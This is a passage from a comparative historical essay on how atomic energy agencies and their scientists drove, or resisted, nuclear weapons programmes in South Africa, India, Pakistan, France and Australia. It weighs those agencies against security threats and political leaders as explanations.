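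The South African project's secrecy also suggests a military purpose, though not conclusively. Stumpf says that the project was top secret because the enrichment work was sensitive and because foreign opinion was turning against PNEs, as the reaction to India's test confirmed. Horton, by contrast, reports that after India's test South African leaders expected little lasting outrage if they carried out their own. Kelley thinks that South Africa could have credibly justified a PNE programme for mining at that time, but that the board's senior officials probably had military ambitions as well.

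People who were in a position to know have given very different dates for the change from a civil to a military programme. Barletta and Ellington collected them:

| Who gave the date | When the weapons programme began |
|---|---|
| A US intelligence report of 1983 | 1973 |
| President F. W. de Klerk, and IAEA officials who checked the programme | 1974 |
| Stumpf, of the atomic energy corporation | About 1977 |
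| Officials of the arms firm Armscor | October 1978 |

Some of these witnesses had reasons to prefer their dates. By Stumpf's date, his own organisation's project was peaceful for most of the time it was in charge. Armscor's date places the military decision under P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in September 1978 and was closely tied to the armed forces. But the disagreement may also be genuine, because a PNE programme has no technical step at which it becomes a weapons programme. The same device, team and test shaft served both purposes, so officials could hold different views of what the programme was for without having to resolve them.

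### How much the war in Angola explains

The war cannot explain the committee of 1969, de Wet's approval in 1971 or the model test of May 1974. Vorster could have had security in mind when he approved the device later in 1974. A coup in Lisbon that April had brought down the Portuguese government, and it was becoming clear that Portugal would leave Angola and Mozambique, the colonies that had separated South Africa from hostile governments to the north. But Cuban forces arrived in Angola in large numbers only from 1975, and Vorster was responding to a proposal that the board had prepared before the situation changed.

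At least one part of the armed forces was interested in nuclear weapons soon afterwards. Liberman (2004), in *Israel and the South African Bomb*, discusses a 1975 South African Defence Force document that recommended buying Israeli Jericho missiles with nuclear warheads. The military was therefore less indifferent than Sagan's account suggests, though the recommendation does not show that officers helped design the board's own device.

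By 1977–78 the threat to South Africa mattered more. The country had withdrawn from its first intervention in Angola after losing covert American support, the United States had stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, and foreign governments were restricting arms sales. In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy for using its nuclear capability. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having the capability. If foreign forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers about the capability, and if they still did not help, it would reveal it publicly or carry out an underground test.

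Sagan finds this strategy odd, since a test might have driven the United States away, and so thinks officials probably devised it to find a use for devices they already had. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, gives the security explanation somewhat more credit. He drew on dozens of interviews and found that the timing of the main decisions fits that explanation, although the threat was remote and nuclear weapons would have been of limited use against it. He also found that secrecy strengthened the nuclear establishment, but that politicians were decisive in both arming and disarming.

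The most likely explanation is that the board took the project as far as a working design for its own reasons, and that the war and South Africa's isolation gave politicians a reason to build an arsenal. Without the board's early work, Vorster and Botha might still have wanted a deterrent in 1977, but they would have had to wait several more years for one.

### How the board lost its bomb

In August 1977 the board was ready to test its first full-scale device in the Kalahari. This was to be a "cold" test, with a core that could not produce a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear test was to follow in 1978. But the Soviet Union, which had discovered the site by satellite, told the United States. Several governments protested, and Vorster's government abandoned the test.

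According to Kelley, the government was deeply embarrassed and blamed scientists who were not used to military security. It arranged to move the weapons work to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Sagan and Horton date the transfer to 1978, but Stumpf puts the decision in 1979. The board still supplied enriched uranium and helped with the physics, but Armscor's engineers designed and built the bombs at their own new plant. Horton rates the scientists' influence as high before 1977 and low afterwards. An agency that presses for a nuclear explosive to gain prestige risks losing control of the project, because once the government wants a weapon, it may prefer to have an arms company make it.

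Armscor then developed its own interest in the programme. In September 1985 Botha confirmed that South Africa would build no more than seven gun-type bombs. Armscor nevertheless obtained money for a large new laboratory, Advena, where it could work on implosion weapons and missile warheads. Horton suggests that the advanced designs had become a way to prolong the programme.

The armed forces were less keen. Kelley found so few military requirements in the programme's documents that he doubts the Defence Force was much involved. Nobody had even specified how powerful the bombs should be. A rehearsal in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and Armscor completed no usable bombs until 1987 or 1988, while the war in Angola was going badly. A government that thought it needed nuclear weapons to survive would surely have moved faster. When de Klerk became president in September 1989, he moved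 almost at once to dismantle the bombs, and the Defence Force did not object.

### Sarabhai and his staff

No head of South Africa's atomic board seems to have resisted the work as Sarabhai did in India. Horton credits the drive of its leading scientists, Ampie Roux and Wally Grant, for the technical foundation. Sarabhai ran the same agency as Bhabha, under almost the same conditions, but wanted neither a bomb nor a PNE. His example is a reason not to conclude from Roux, Grant and Bhabha that anyone who runs an atomic agency will want a bomb for the money and prestige it brings the agency. Sarabhai had another route to prestige in the space programme, which he tried to raise to the same standing as the nuclear one.

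Ji's study of the files in the prime minister's secretariat shows that officials were discussing Bhabha's successor the day after his death, and that Sarabhai was the favoured candidate from the beginning. Others in the agency had different plans. Homi Sethna, for example, wanted to expand India's nuclear facilities. Gandhi could change the advice she would receive by choosing the chairman, but it is not certain that she chose Sarabhai for his views on the bomb.

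Sarabhai also inherited the powers Bhabha had obtained for himself. A government resolution of 1958 had given the Atomic Energy Commission full executive and financial authority and its chairman a dominant position. The secretariat looked up these rules in May 1966, just before Sarabhai's appointment became public. Because Bhabha had wanted only a small group to have a say in atomic policy, few people could stop Sarabhai from reversing it.

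Sagan's model is therefore right that scientists pressed for the bomb, but the members of an atomic energy establishment do not always agree. In India, the bomb's supporters were a group of physicists and engineers within the agency, and for a time the chairman, Sarabhai, was not among them. He could take away the group's papers and its official project, but he did not dismiss its members, and the reactors and the plutonium plant kept operating. When the work resumed, the people who knew how to do it were therefore still at Trombay.

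## Pakistan: a divided commission, a political patron and two rival laboratories

Pakistan's atomic agency was also divided over the bomb, but its chairman from 1960 to 1972, Ishrat Husain Usmani, was cautious. He thought the main purpose of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) was to produce electricity. In those years the people who pressed hardest for nuclear weapons were the politician Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, several diplomats close to him, a Pakistani engineer at the IAEA in Vienna, and a few junior PAEC staff.

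Most of this history comes from interviews and memoirs, because Pakistan keeps its official papers closed. Feroz Hassan Khan gives the fullest account in *Eating Grass* (2012). He spent the last ten years of his army career working on the nuclear programme. The government let him interview retired scientists and officials but checked his questions in advance. He warns that PAEC and a rival laboratory both exaggerated their own successes and played down each other's, often with the help of friendly journalists.

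### A commission built for electricity

The government founded the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) in 1956 to take up the American offer of Atoms for Peace. Its first chairman, Nazir Ahmad, failed to obtain a reactor. In 1959 the United States was reluctant to supply one type of reactor because it might have helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons.

Usmani had a doctorate in atomic physics from Imperial College London but had made his career in the civil service. General Ayub Khan, who seized power in 1958, appointed him on the recommendation of Abdus Salam, a theoretical physicist who advised Ayub on science and later won a Nobel Prize. In a television interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Ishrat Husain Usmani* (1986), Usmani recalled telling Ayub that atomic energy was not "a biblical or koranic injunction". He said that a programme needed a focus, and that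 the focus should be electric power.

He began by training scientists. According to South Asia Times' *From Atoms for Peace to Nuclear Deterrence*, an overview published in 2026, PAEC recruited fifty science graduates a year and sent them abroad for doctorates. By 1961 it had placed 70 Pakistanis in American atomic laboratories, as Leslie found, and as many again in places such as Harwell in Britain and Chalk River in Canada. Several hundred had gone abroad by the end of the decade. Those who returned worked in hospitals, farming research centres and a new institute near Islamabad, the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology (PINSTECH). Its small research reactor could never have supplied the plutonium for a bomb.

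Usmani's largest project was a power station at Karachi. He negotiated it himself, and in May 1965 Pakistan signed a contract with Canadian General Electric for a 137-megawatt heavy-water reactor. Ayub's government allotted 724 million rupees to nuclear development between 1960 and 1968, and 400 million of it went to Karachi. Canada lent money for the reactor on condition that the IAEA could inspect it.

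The strongest objection to inspection came from Pakistan's foreign ministry. Agha Shahi, then an official there, argued that Pakistan should get the same terms as India, which had received the CIRUS reactor without inspections. The Canadians replied that India had paid for its reactor in full and that Pakistan could do the same. Canada had in fact supplied CIRUS as aid, but Pakistan's finance ministry wanted the loan and Shahi lost. Pakistan's reactor started up in August 1971. Unlike in India, where Bhabha had led the resistance to foreign controls, in Pakistan it was led by diplomats, and the head of the atomic agency later said that he had believed in international inspections.

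But Usmani had some interest in military uses. Shahi recalled that both he and Salam wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant for $25 million while France would still sell it without strict safeguards. In the spring of 1967 Usmani lectured at army headquarters on "The Mysteries of the Atom". Syed Refaqat, an officer who was present, told Feroz Khan that the audience was bored until Usmani mentioned that the same technology could make a bomb, and then gave him a standing ovation. Refaqat dated the army's enthusiasm for nuclear weapons to that talk, though he also said that the army did not react to India's programme until 1974.

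Ishfaq Ahmad, who worked under Usmani and chaired PAEC in the 1990s, said Usmani had always thought that Pakistan would have to respond if India "did something". Feroz Khan concludes that Usmani was quietly building a "standby nuclear capability". But in the 1986 interview, Usmani counted himself among the "conscientious objectors" who preferred to find peaceful uses for the atom. Each version suited the person telling it, since Usmani had gone on to a career at the United Nations and his former colleagues were describing a programme that most Pakistanis were proud of. The request for a reprocessing plant fits Ishfaq Ahmad's version better. Usmani probably wanted Pakistan to have a weapons option one day, but there is no good evidence that he asked for a bomb.

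### The 1965 proposal

Bhutto was foreign minister until 1966 and the minister in charge of atomic energy. He and his diplomats thought that China's test and India's uninspected reactor had changed the region, that the United States was an unreliable ally, and that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would soon make the technology hard to buy. The finance minister, the planners and the army chief, General Musa Khan, were more cautious because they feared losing American weapons and foreign loans and doubted that India could build a bomb. Pakistan's first lobby for nuclear weapons therefore formed mainly in the foreign ministry, with little help from the army or the atomic agency.

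Bhutto's best technical ally was Munir Ahmad Khan, a nuclear engineer who had trained at Argonne and worked on reactors at the IAEA. Munir Khan had visited Trombay in 1964, seen the CIRUS reactor and decided that India was well on its way to a bomb. Usmani had dismissed Bhabha's claim that India could build one in 18 months because, he argued, India had no reactor of its own to make the plutonium. He was presumably counting on India's promise to Canada. India's 1974 explosion showed that Munir Khan had judged that promise better.

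In October 1965, weeks after Pakistan's unsuccessful war with India over Kashmir, Munir Khan described to Bhutto what he had seen. Bhutto arranged for him to put the case to Ayub that December. By Munir Khan's account, he told Ayub that nuclear technology was freely available, that India and Israel were both acquiring it, and that the cost would be no more than $150 million. Ayub answered that Pakistan was too poor to spend so much, and that if it ever needed the bomb, "we will buy it off the shelf". Bhutto, who was waiting in the hotel lobby, told Munir Khan when he heard of the refusal, "Don't worry, our turn will come!"

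At the official exchange rate of 4.76 rupees to the dollar, $150 million was about as much as Ayub's government allotted to all nuclear work between 1960 and 1968. Bhabha had told Indian listeners that fifty bombs would cost a seventh as much. It is unclear what the $150 million would have bought, but any realistic estimate had to include a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant, because Pakistan, unlike India, had neither.

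Accounts of the meeting differ. In *Beyond the Bomb*, a biography of Munir Khan that Dawn excerpted in January 2026, Farhatullah Babar writes that the request was for reprocessing technology, that Ayub relied on China's "nuclear umbrella", and that the meeting took place in London. Feroz Khan puts it at the "Rochester Hotel" in New York, which may be a slip for the Dorchester in London. The two accounts are not independent, because Babar was PAEC's director of information under Munir Khan, and Feroz Khan quotes Munir Khan's recollections.

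The earliest version is in a speech Munir Khan gave in November 1972, when Bhutto inaugurated the Karachi reactor. Khan recalled that he had pleaded with "higher-ups" in 1965 and that they had dismissed him as "another mad man who thought like Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto". In the speech he talked about what atomic energy could do for the country's development and did not mention weapons. He would probably not have mentioned them at a public ceremony at a Canadian-built reactor, but the speech is still better evidence that the meeting took place than it is for the details.

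Ayub's refusal is easier to explain. The United States had cut off arms supplies because of the war, which he blamed on the advice of Bhutto, whom he dismissed in June 1966. He also doubted that India could use a bomb if it had one. When Shahi tried again in 1967, through a defence official who played golf with the president, Ayub asked why the foreign ministry was so "jittery" and how India would deliver its weapons. His diary for that year shows that he thought nuclear arms a ruinous waste.

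Munir Khan did not work for PAEC in 1965, and nothing suggests that the commission backed his proposal. He gave technical support to Bhutto, who already wanted nuclear weapons and asked that same year for 300 million rupees to buy a French reprocessing plant. The president turned both men down.

### Engineers against their chairman

PAEC had its own lobby, but its members were few and junior. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, an engineer who had worked on reactors in Britain, returned in 1967 and soon quarrelled with his superiors. He told Feroz Khan in 2006 that he and two colleagues had written to Usmani demanding a weapons programme and listing the plants it would need. When they delivered the letter to the guesthouse where Usmani was staying, he came out in a rage and they ran away.

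In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan again, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. The day after the surrender, Mahmood and other engineers marched in Rawalpindi. They argued that technologists, not soldiers, had failed, and that India would never have dared to attack a nuclear-armed Pakistan. Their supervisors reprimanded them for taking part in politics. The engineers responded by forming the Association of Nuclear Engineers for a Nuclear Pakistan, with Mahmood as general secretary.

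Mahmood later said, "We were the bomb lobby." If his dates are right, the group had asked for weapons before the defeat that seemed to justify them, as Sagan's model would predict. But Mahmood is the main source for his own importance, and even by his account the commission's management treated the group as a disciplinary problem.

### The meeting at Multan

The defeat brought down the military government, and Bhutto became president on 20 December 1971. Within a month he called the country's scientists to a conference. He first announced it for Quetta, then moved it to Multan, where the guests met under a tent on a party colleague's lawn. Most accounts date it to 20 January 1972, though South Asia Times gives 24 January. Mahmood sent Bhutto a telegram asking for a chance to speak, but only after Bhutto had announced the conference.

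People who were there remembered it differently:

| Whose account | Connection with the meeting | What Bhutto wanted | How the scientists behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood, to Feroz Khan | Spoke from the stage | An atomic bomb, and a date for it | They shouted out numbers "like in a fish market" |
| Ishfaq Ahmad, to Feroz Khan | PAEC scientist who also spoke | Results "if something happens"; he never said "bomb" | Like novices |
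| Fayyazuddin, to Pervez Hoodbhoy | Physicist in the audience | Action, in a calmer tone than in his public speeches | They outbid each other as if at an auction |
| Usmani, in 1986 | On the platform as chairman | To hand out jobs at a "carnival show" | He did not describe it |
| Babar | Absent, and not yet at PAEC | A bomb in three years | They agreed in chorus |

Hoodbhoy, a physicist who knew several of the people involved, published Fayyazuddin's recollection in Newsweek Pakistan in 2013.

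The accounts also disagree about secrecy. Babar writes of an undisclosed venue and scientists who could not tell their families where they were going. Ishfaq Ahmad recalled at least 400 people in the tent, including foreigners and journalists, and Mahmood remembered having to sit in the press area. If reporters were present, Bhutto is unlikely to have explicitly ordered a bomb, because they would have reported it. Ishfaq Ahmad's version, in which Bhutto hinted and everyone understood, is therefore the most believable. Mahmood may have mixed what he heard that day with Bhutto's well-known vow that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb.

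There is little disagreement about how the scientists behaved. They offered to build a bomb in ten years, then seven, five and three, though hardly any of them knew what the work involved. PAEC did not carry out its first cold test, which involves no nuclear explosion, until March 1983.

Babar writes that Usmani raised practical objections, urging Bhutto to "look into the eye of truth" and saying that Pakistan had no metallurgists and no steel industry. It is uncertain whether he also objected in principle. Western newspapers later quoted him as saying that Bhutto had asked him to take the programme to its "logical conclusion" and that he had refused. Salam, however, told Babar that Usmani had whispered to him on the platform, saying he had moral doubts but wanted to help the president.

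At the end of the meeting Bhutto announced that Munir Khan would replace Usmani. Feroz Khan says this shocked Usmani and everyone else in the tent. Babar writes that Usmani resigned after the appointment, while Usmani said he had already decided to leave. Usmani and Feroz Khan agree that Bhutto had chosen to replace Usmani before the scientists started bidding. Usmani's caution was one reason, but he and Bhutto had also clashed over personal matters, including Usmani's refusal to hire a building contractor whom Bhutto favoured. Bhutto gave him a post at the science ministry, then had him tried on a flimsy charge of spying on China, a matter the judge found trivial.

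### Who recruited whom

The push for a bomb came much more from Bhutto than from the scientists. He had wanted one since at least 1965. He called the meeting, having already chosen PAEC's next chairman, and asked the question that set off the bidding. That evening he told Munir Khan that PAEC would no longer answer to any ministry and that Khan should report directly to the president. In India, Bhabha had asked Nehru for the same arrangement and got it, whereas Bhutto imposed it to gain control of an agency whose outgoing chairman he did not trust.

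Sagan's idea that scientists can steer a decision through their estimates also fits this case poorly. Bhutto heard an accurate warning from the most senior official in the field and preferred the promises of people who knew less. Those promises may have encouraged him, but he needed little persuading.

Munir Khan is the hardest person to classify. He later called his friendship with Bhutto the real "bomb lobby" and compared it to the alliance of Nehru and Bhabha. The comparison overstates his position, because unlike Bhabha, he had no agency behind him until Bhutto gave him one. Still, Munir Khan had argued for the bomb for six years before he was in a position to build it, and he gained a great deal when his side won.

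Usmani's removal also shows that a sceptical chairman could do much less in Pakistan than in India. Vikram Sarabhai could halt India's explosives work in 1966 because the prime minister left him in charge, whereas Usmani served under a president who wanted such work done.

Comparing Ayub with Bhutto does not isolate the effect of the leader, because the threat changed too. By the time Bhutto took power, Pakistan had lost half its population and its army had surrendered. That defeat created the strongest security motive for a bomb, and Bhutto might never have come to power without it. But he had favoured the bomb before the defeat, and Ayub had rejected the idea just after an earlier war with India. Bhutto would very probably have started a weapons programme even without the scientists' enthusiasm. Mahmood's association would probably have continued to be reprimanded until at least 1974 if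 Bhutto had not taken power.

PAEC as an organisation had good reason to welcome the change. It had lost its centre in Dhaka and nearly half its trained staff when Bangladesh separated, and a weapons programme could bring it money, protection and a new purpose. But these gains came after Bhutto's decision, and there is no sign that PAEC's leaders campaigned for them.

The work began cheaply. Around September 1972 Salam asked his former student Riazuddin, Fayyazuddin's twin brother, to form a small group to design a bomb. Riazuddin went to the United States and bought copies of declassified reports for a few hundred dollars. Large sums came only after India's test, when Bhutto approved $450 million in February 1975 for a uranium mine, a chemical plant and an enrichment plant. This was three times the estimate Munir Khan had given Ayub ten years earlier.

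### A second laboratory

The enrichment plant owed much to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands who was not related to Munir Khan. He had access to the work of URENCO, a European company that enriched uranium in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. According to another article in Dawn, he wrote to Bhutto on 17 September 1974, offered his services and advised him to take the uranium route to a weapon. In this case the scientist approached the government first, but it had already been working towards a bomb for more than two years.

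Mahmood was the enrichment project's first director. A. Q. Khan then returned to Pakistan, and Krepon (2012) writes in *The Battle of the Khans* that A. Q. Khan found it difficult to work under Munir Khan "or anybody else". From July 1976 A. Q. Khan headed a separate organisation at Kahuta, later named the Khan Research Laboratories. Mahmood, who had campaigned inside PAEC for the bomb, lost the project to a newcomer with more direct access to the prime minister.

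Pakistan now had two nuclear organisations, each with a product to promote. PAEC worked on plutonium and solid-fuelled missiles, while A. Q. Khan's laboratory worked on enriched uranium and liquid-fuelled missiles. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, played the heads of the two organisations against each other, siding first with A. Q. Khan and later with PAEC's Munir Khan.

Some of the duplication made sense, because a country facing embargoes had reason not to depend on one method, and Bhutto had told PAEC from the start to pursue both plutonium and enrichment. Two families of missiles are harder to justify on those grounds. Once both laboratories existed, neither had any reason to say that the other's work was enough. Their rivalry is the clearest case in Pakistan of the process Sagan describes, but it began after the decision to seek a bomb and so did not cause it.

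There is less evidence about money than about personal rivalry, because so much of the spending was secret. Riazuddin had to account to PAEC for a budget of a few thousand dollars in the 1970s. Hoodbhoy writes that the nuclear establishment later spent millions without records and that corruption followed. He also describes a dispute in 2006, when nuclear officials wanted to buy a particle accelerator with more than 400 million rupees from the higher education budget. He and Riazuddin objected that it had little scientific use. Nearly 150 technical staff from PAEC, the Kahuta laboratory and a third weapons organisation filled a university auditorium to shout them down, and the purchase went ahead. Hoodbhoy is a long-standing critic of the establishment, and the officials would no doubt tell the story differently. If his account is broadly right, the rival laboratories could act together when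 someone questioned their spending.

### The 1998 tests and the quarrel over credit

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 gave both laboratories an opportunity. When an army general telephoned PAEC's Samar Mubarakmand for his assessment of the first three tests, Mubarakmand answered "Congratulations", because Pakistan could now test as well. On 13 May the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met his military chiefs and senior ministers. A. Q. Khan and Mubarakmand each argued for his own laboratory. Krepon considers the choice between the laboratories the most revealing episode in their rivalry.

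Sharif chose PAEC. On 18 May he told its chairman, Ishfaq Ahmad, to carry out the explosion, and ten days later PAEC set off its devices in the Chagai hills. It had already dug the test tunnels and had been running cold tests since 1983, which was probably reason enough to choose it. The laboratories were competing over who would conduct the test, but Sharif also faced pressure from abroad over whether to hold one. An Indian minister was warning Pakistan of the consequences of India's new power, while President Clinton was promising rewards for restraint. Both scientists in the room stood to gain from a test, so Sharif was unlikely to hear the case against it from them. Some weeks later Riazuddin, who no longer worked with the weapons teams, wrote to Sharif urging that Pakistan sign the treaty banning further tests, but received no reply.

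The quarrel over credit has outlasted most of the participants. Munir Khan died in 1999 and received a major national honour only in 2012. Babar presents him as an "unsung hero" who suffered for his discretion while others sought publicity. The biography is useful for what Munir Khan and Salam told Babar, but Babar repeats some of his subject's claims too readily. He reports Munir Khan's view that no scientist in India had ever boasted publicly about the country's nuclear capabilities, although Bhabha had done so in October 1964. He also quotes Riazuddin as saying that under Munir Khan PAEC put in place all the key elements "except uranium enrichment". That is a very large exception, because the bomb Munir Khan had told Riazuddin to design needed up to 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

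A. Q. Khan's admirers are no more careful. *The missing data of our nuclear journey* (Ansari, 2026), a letter to Dawn about the excerpts, claims that Salam and his hand-picked team abandoned the project in 1974, and that Bhutto then gave all of it to A. Q. Khan. Salam did lose his influence that year, when parliament declared his Ahmadi sect non-Muslim. But Riazuddin stayed, and later led PAEC's work on the explosives that trigger a bomb. The letter also puts Fayyazuddin on the design team, but Hoodbhoy and Leslie both say he did not join it.

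Public accounts of Pakistan's bomb still favour A. Q. Khan, even though he became the centre of an international scandal in 2004 over the sale of nuclear technology. On the fifth anniversary of his death, Radio Pakistan's *Death anniversary of nuclear scientist Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan today* (2026) credited him with making the country a nuclear power, and Hilali's *Dr Khan* (2026) called him the programme's founding father. But PAEC had already been working on a bomb for two years when he wrote to Bhutto. His laboratory enriched the uranium, and PAEC designed the device and prepared the test site.

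## France and Australia: similar lobbies with and without lasting political support

In both France and Australia, the heads of the atomic agencies wanted a weapons option before their governments had agreed to seek one. Pierre Guillaumat ran the French agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), from 1951 to 1958, and the agency's plutonium went into the bomb that France exploded in 1960. Philip Baxter led the Australian Atomic Energy Commission (AAEC) through the 1960s but never got the plutonium-producing reactor he asked for.

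### A French agency that answered to no ministry

General Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the CEA in October 1945. Raoul Dautry, a politician, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a Communist, had persuaded de Gaulle that atomic energy would raise France's standing and speed its recovery from the war. *Political Designs* (Hecht 2019), a history of the country's first large reactors, quotes the founding ordinance, which gave the agency work in "science, industry, and national defense" and called for "great freedom of action". The CEA reported to no particular ministry and escaped the financial controls on other state enterprises. Homi Bhabha obtained much the same independence in India a few years later.

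The mention of defence suggests that the founders wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb. *The creation of the atomic energy commisariat* goes further and treats the agency as evidence that de Gaulle meant to regain France's position by building one. But for the next few years the CEA looked for uranium and built research reactors, and a bomb seemed technically and politically out of reach.

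Joliot-Curie was the scientific head, with the title of high commissioner, and Dautry was administrator general. In 1950 Joliot-Curie said publicly that he would not build a bomb. American leaders objected to having a Communist in such a post, and the French government dismissed him that April. Francis Perrin, a less outspoken physicist, replaced him a year later. During that year, according to *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, a reorganisation concentrated decision-making power in the administrator general. Dautry died in August 1951, and Guillaumat succeeded him that November.

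The government had therefore removed the official most likely to refuse to make plutonium for weapons and left his successor with less power to object. In India, the commission's chairman also controlled its administration, which helped Sarabhai halt the explosives work.

### The plutonium plan of 1952

The first push for a larger programme came from Félix Gaillard, a member of parliament who became the government's representative on the CEA's steering committee in 1951. He told its members that a 20-billion-franc plan for industrial atomic energy would be easier to justify than a 3-billion-franc plan for basic research. Perrin and other scientists doubted that the CEA could carry out so much work. François de Rose, from the foreign ministry, supported Gaillard, arguing that France would be glad of an early start if Germany ever began a large nuclear programme.

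The committee chose reactors that ran on natural uranium, which France had, because nobody would sell France enriched uranium. It set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, about enough for two bombs. Officially the plutonium was for future breeder reactors, but Hecht finds that almost everyone on the committee was thinking of its military potential. Li, in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb*, instead attributes the choice of natural uranium to civil policy, citing France's uranium supply, technical resources and finances. These considerations would have favoured natural uranium whatever the purpose, but they do not explain how the CEA then designed the reactors.

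Parliament approved the plan in July 1952 with little debate. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* puts the budget at 38 billion francs. Gaillard spoke of prestige, industry and energy. He did not tell the deputies that the reactors could make weapon-grade plutonium, but he said that France should not publicly give up the right to build a bomb.

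The best evidence of what the CEA wanted is the design of G2, the second of its reactors at Marcoule, on the Rhône. Its engineers calculated that fuel should stay in the reactor for no more than 250 days if the plutonium was to be suitable for a bomb. This was a very wasteful way to use fuel for generating electricity. The core held up to 33,600 pieces of fuel, and stopping the reactor to replace them would have taken too long, so the CEA asked for a machine that could change the fuel while the reactor was running. The contractor built one with lock chambers encased in 56 tons of metal and concrete.

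The designers' own calculations record why fuel was changed so often at Marcoule, whereas American analysts had to guess why India did the same at its CIRUS reactor. Électricité de France (EDF), the state power company, could attach generating equipment as long as it did not interfere with plutonium production. The G2 reactor produced 25 megawatts of electricity at best, which was enough for the CEA to present it as a prototype power station.

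Guillaumat was a mining engineer by training. He and Pierre Taranger, who ran the CEA's industrial division, told their senior engineers to build a plutonium plant as fast as possible. Guillaumat also negotiated an agreement for the defence ministry to pay for a third reactor, which more than doubled the CEA's funding. But Hecht presents him as an enthusiast for a French bomb, and his long loyalty to de Gaulle makes it hard to treat the budget as his main motive.

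He also resisted international limits. According to Theatrum Belli, a proposed European defence treaty would have allowed France only 500 grams of plutonium a year, a twentieth of what the first Marcoule reactor, G1, could make. The French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954, largely for reasons other than the plutonium limit.

### What ministers had decided by 1958

France had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958. The first ministerial discussions of a bomb in Hecht's account took place in late 1954, under Pierre Mendès-France. Guillaumat and the defence minister wanted an official decision to build one. Mendès-France recalled asking which research had economic value and which was purely military. The officials conferred in a corner of his office, then told him they could not separate the two for another three years. He let the research continue without deciding whether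 to build a bomb, and his government fell two months later.

This is Mendès-France's own recollection, and it spares him most of the responsibility for what followed. If it is accurate, the officials' answer was misleading, because the CEA had nearly finished designing G1 before anyone suggested using it to generate electricity, though the plutonium could still have gone into breeder reactors.

The next few governments also avoided a firm decision. Gaillard, who had sponsored the plutonium plan, became prime minister in late 1957. In April 1958 he signed an order to have a bomb ready to test in early 1960. When he signed it, G1 was running and G2 was almost complete. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* gives 22 July 1958 as the day the test was set for the first quarter of 1960. De Gaulle had returned to power seven weeks earlier and had made Guillaumat his minister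 for the armed forces. The bomb exploded in the Sahara on 13 February 1960.

In his 1965 history, Lawrence Scheinman traced France's nuclear force, often credited to de Gaulle, to agencies of the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that de Gaulle replaced in 1958. Driggs (1966), reviewing the book in *Atomic Energy Policy in France Under the Fourth Republic*, thought Scheinman had clearly proved the point. Hecht adds that France could not have tested its bomb on schedule without the Marcoule reactors. Ministers still made the final decision, but officials had ensured that Prime Minister Gaillard could order a bomb and expect one in two years, much sooner than if he had first had to build the reactors.

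### Indochina, Suez and France's rank

Many historians give more weight to France's concerns about security and status than to the CEA's influence. Chakma notes that scholars cite France as an example of all three explanations: a security threat, a search for prestige, and pressure from officials such as Guillaumat and Taranger.

On the security view, France learned in the 1950s that it could not rely on its allies. In May 1954 its army surrendered to Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu after the United States had declined to intervene. In November 1956 American pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt at Suez, while the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on both countries. The United States then offered Britain, but not France, a limited nuclear partnership. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee 2013), a volume of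 official documents, links this exclusion to a French defence policy of May 1957 that prioritised a nuclear deterrent.

These events help explain why Gaillard ordered a bomb when earlier prime ministers had not, but they cannot explain why France had the plutonium. Parliament approved the plan almost two years before Dien Bien Phu, and G1 started up ten months before the Suez invasion. The colonial wars also made the project harder to afford. Journe and Billaud (2008) write that many decision-makers opposed a long and expensive programme while France was fighting in Indochina and then Algeria.

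Concern about France's rank began early enough to influence the plan. De Rose raised the possibility of a German programme in 1951, and Gaillard spoke of glory in 1952. But governments did not order a bomb for another six years. Meanwhile, Guillaumat kept the work going, and the crises gave ministers stronger reasons to use what he had built.

### Australia's airmen and their rival plan

Australia's government set up the AAEC in 1953. Baxter was a British chemical engineer with direct experience of bomb materials. The Australian Dictionary of Biography records that he worked at the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge during the war and later helped develop Britain's plutonium separation plant.

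Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, found that Baxter tried in the 1950s to win support for a stock of weapon-grade plutonium by proposing first a power reactor and then a research reactor. Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, instead bought a British research reactor that was unsuitable for producing such plutonium. Menzies wanted to rely on Australia's "great and powerful friends", and had let Britain test its bombs on Australian territory partly to commit Britain to Australia's defence.

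The armed forces also wanted nuclear weapons, but preferred to buy them. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh 1997) reconstructs their campaign from then newly released files. In 1956 the air minister proposed acquiring British bombs for Australian aircraft, and Air Marshal Frederick Scherger kept pressing for them. Baxter proposed a plant at Mount Isa, in Queensland, to make plutonium for Britain and possibly for an Australian weapons programme. The government preferred the air force's plan.

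Menzies then raised the matter with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in January 1958, mentioning pressure from the atomic energy authority and his own considerable doubts. When officers continued to discuss bombs with their British counterparts, Menzies had his defence minister forbid them to do so without permission. In 1961 he asked Britain to promise Australia nuclear weapons if it ever needed them, but let the request lapse a few months later.

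### The nuclear treaty and a sceptical Treasury

China's nuclear test in October 1964, Britain's plans to withdraw its forces from Asia, and doubts about the American commitment there made an Australian-built bomb more attractive. The AAEC began secret research on uranium enrichment in 1965. That November, its officials told the Department of External Affairs that a power reactor would cut at least five years from the time needed to develop weapons. The cabinet of Harold Holt, who succeeded Menzies in January 1966, rejected a proposal for such a reactor.

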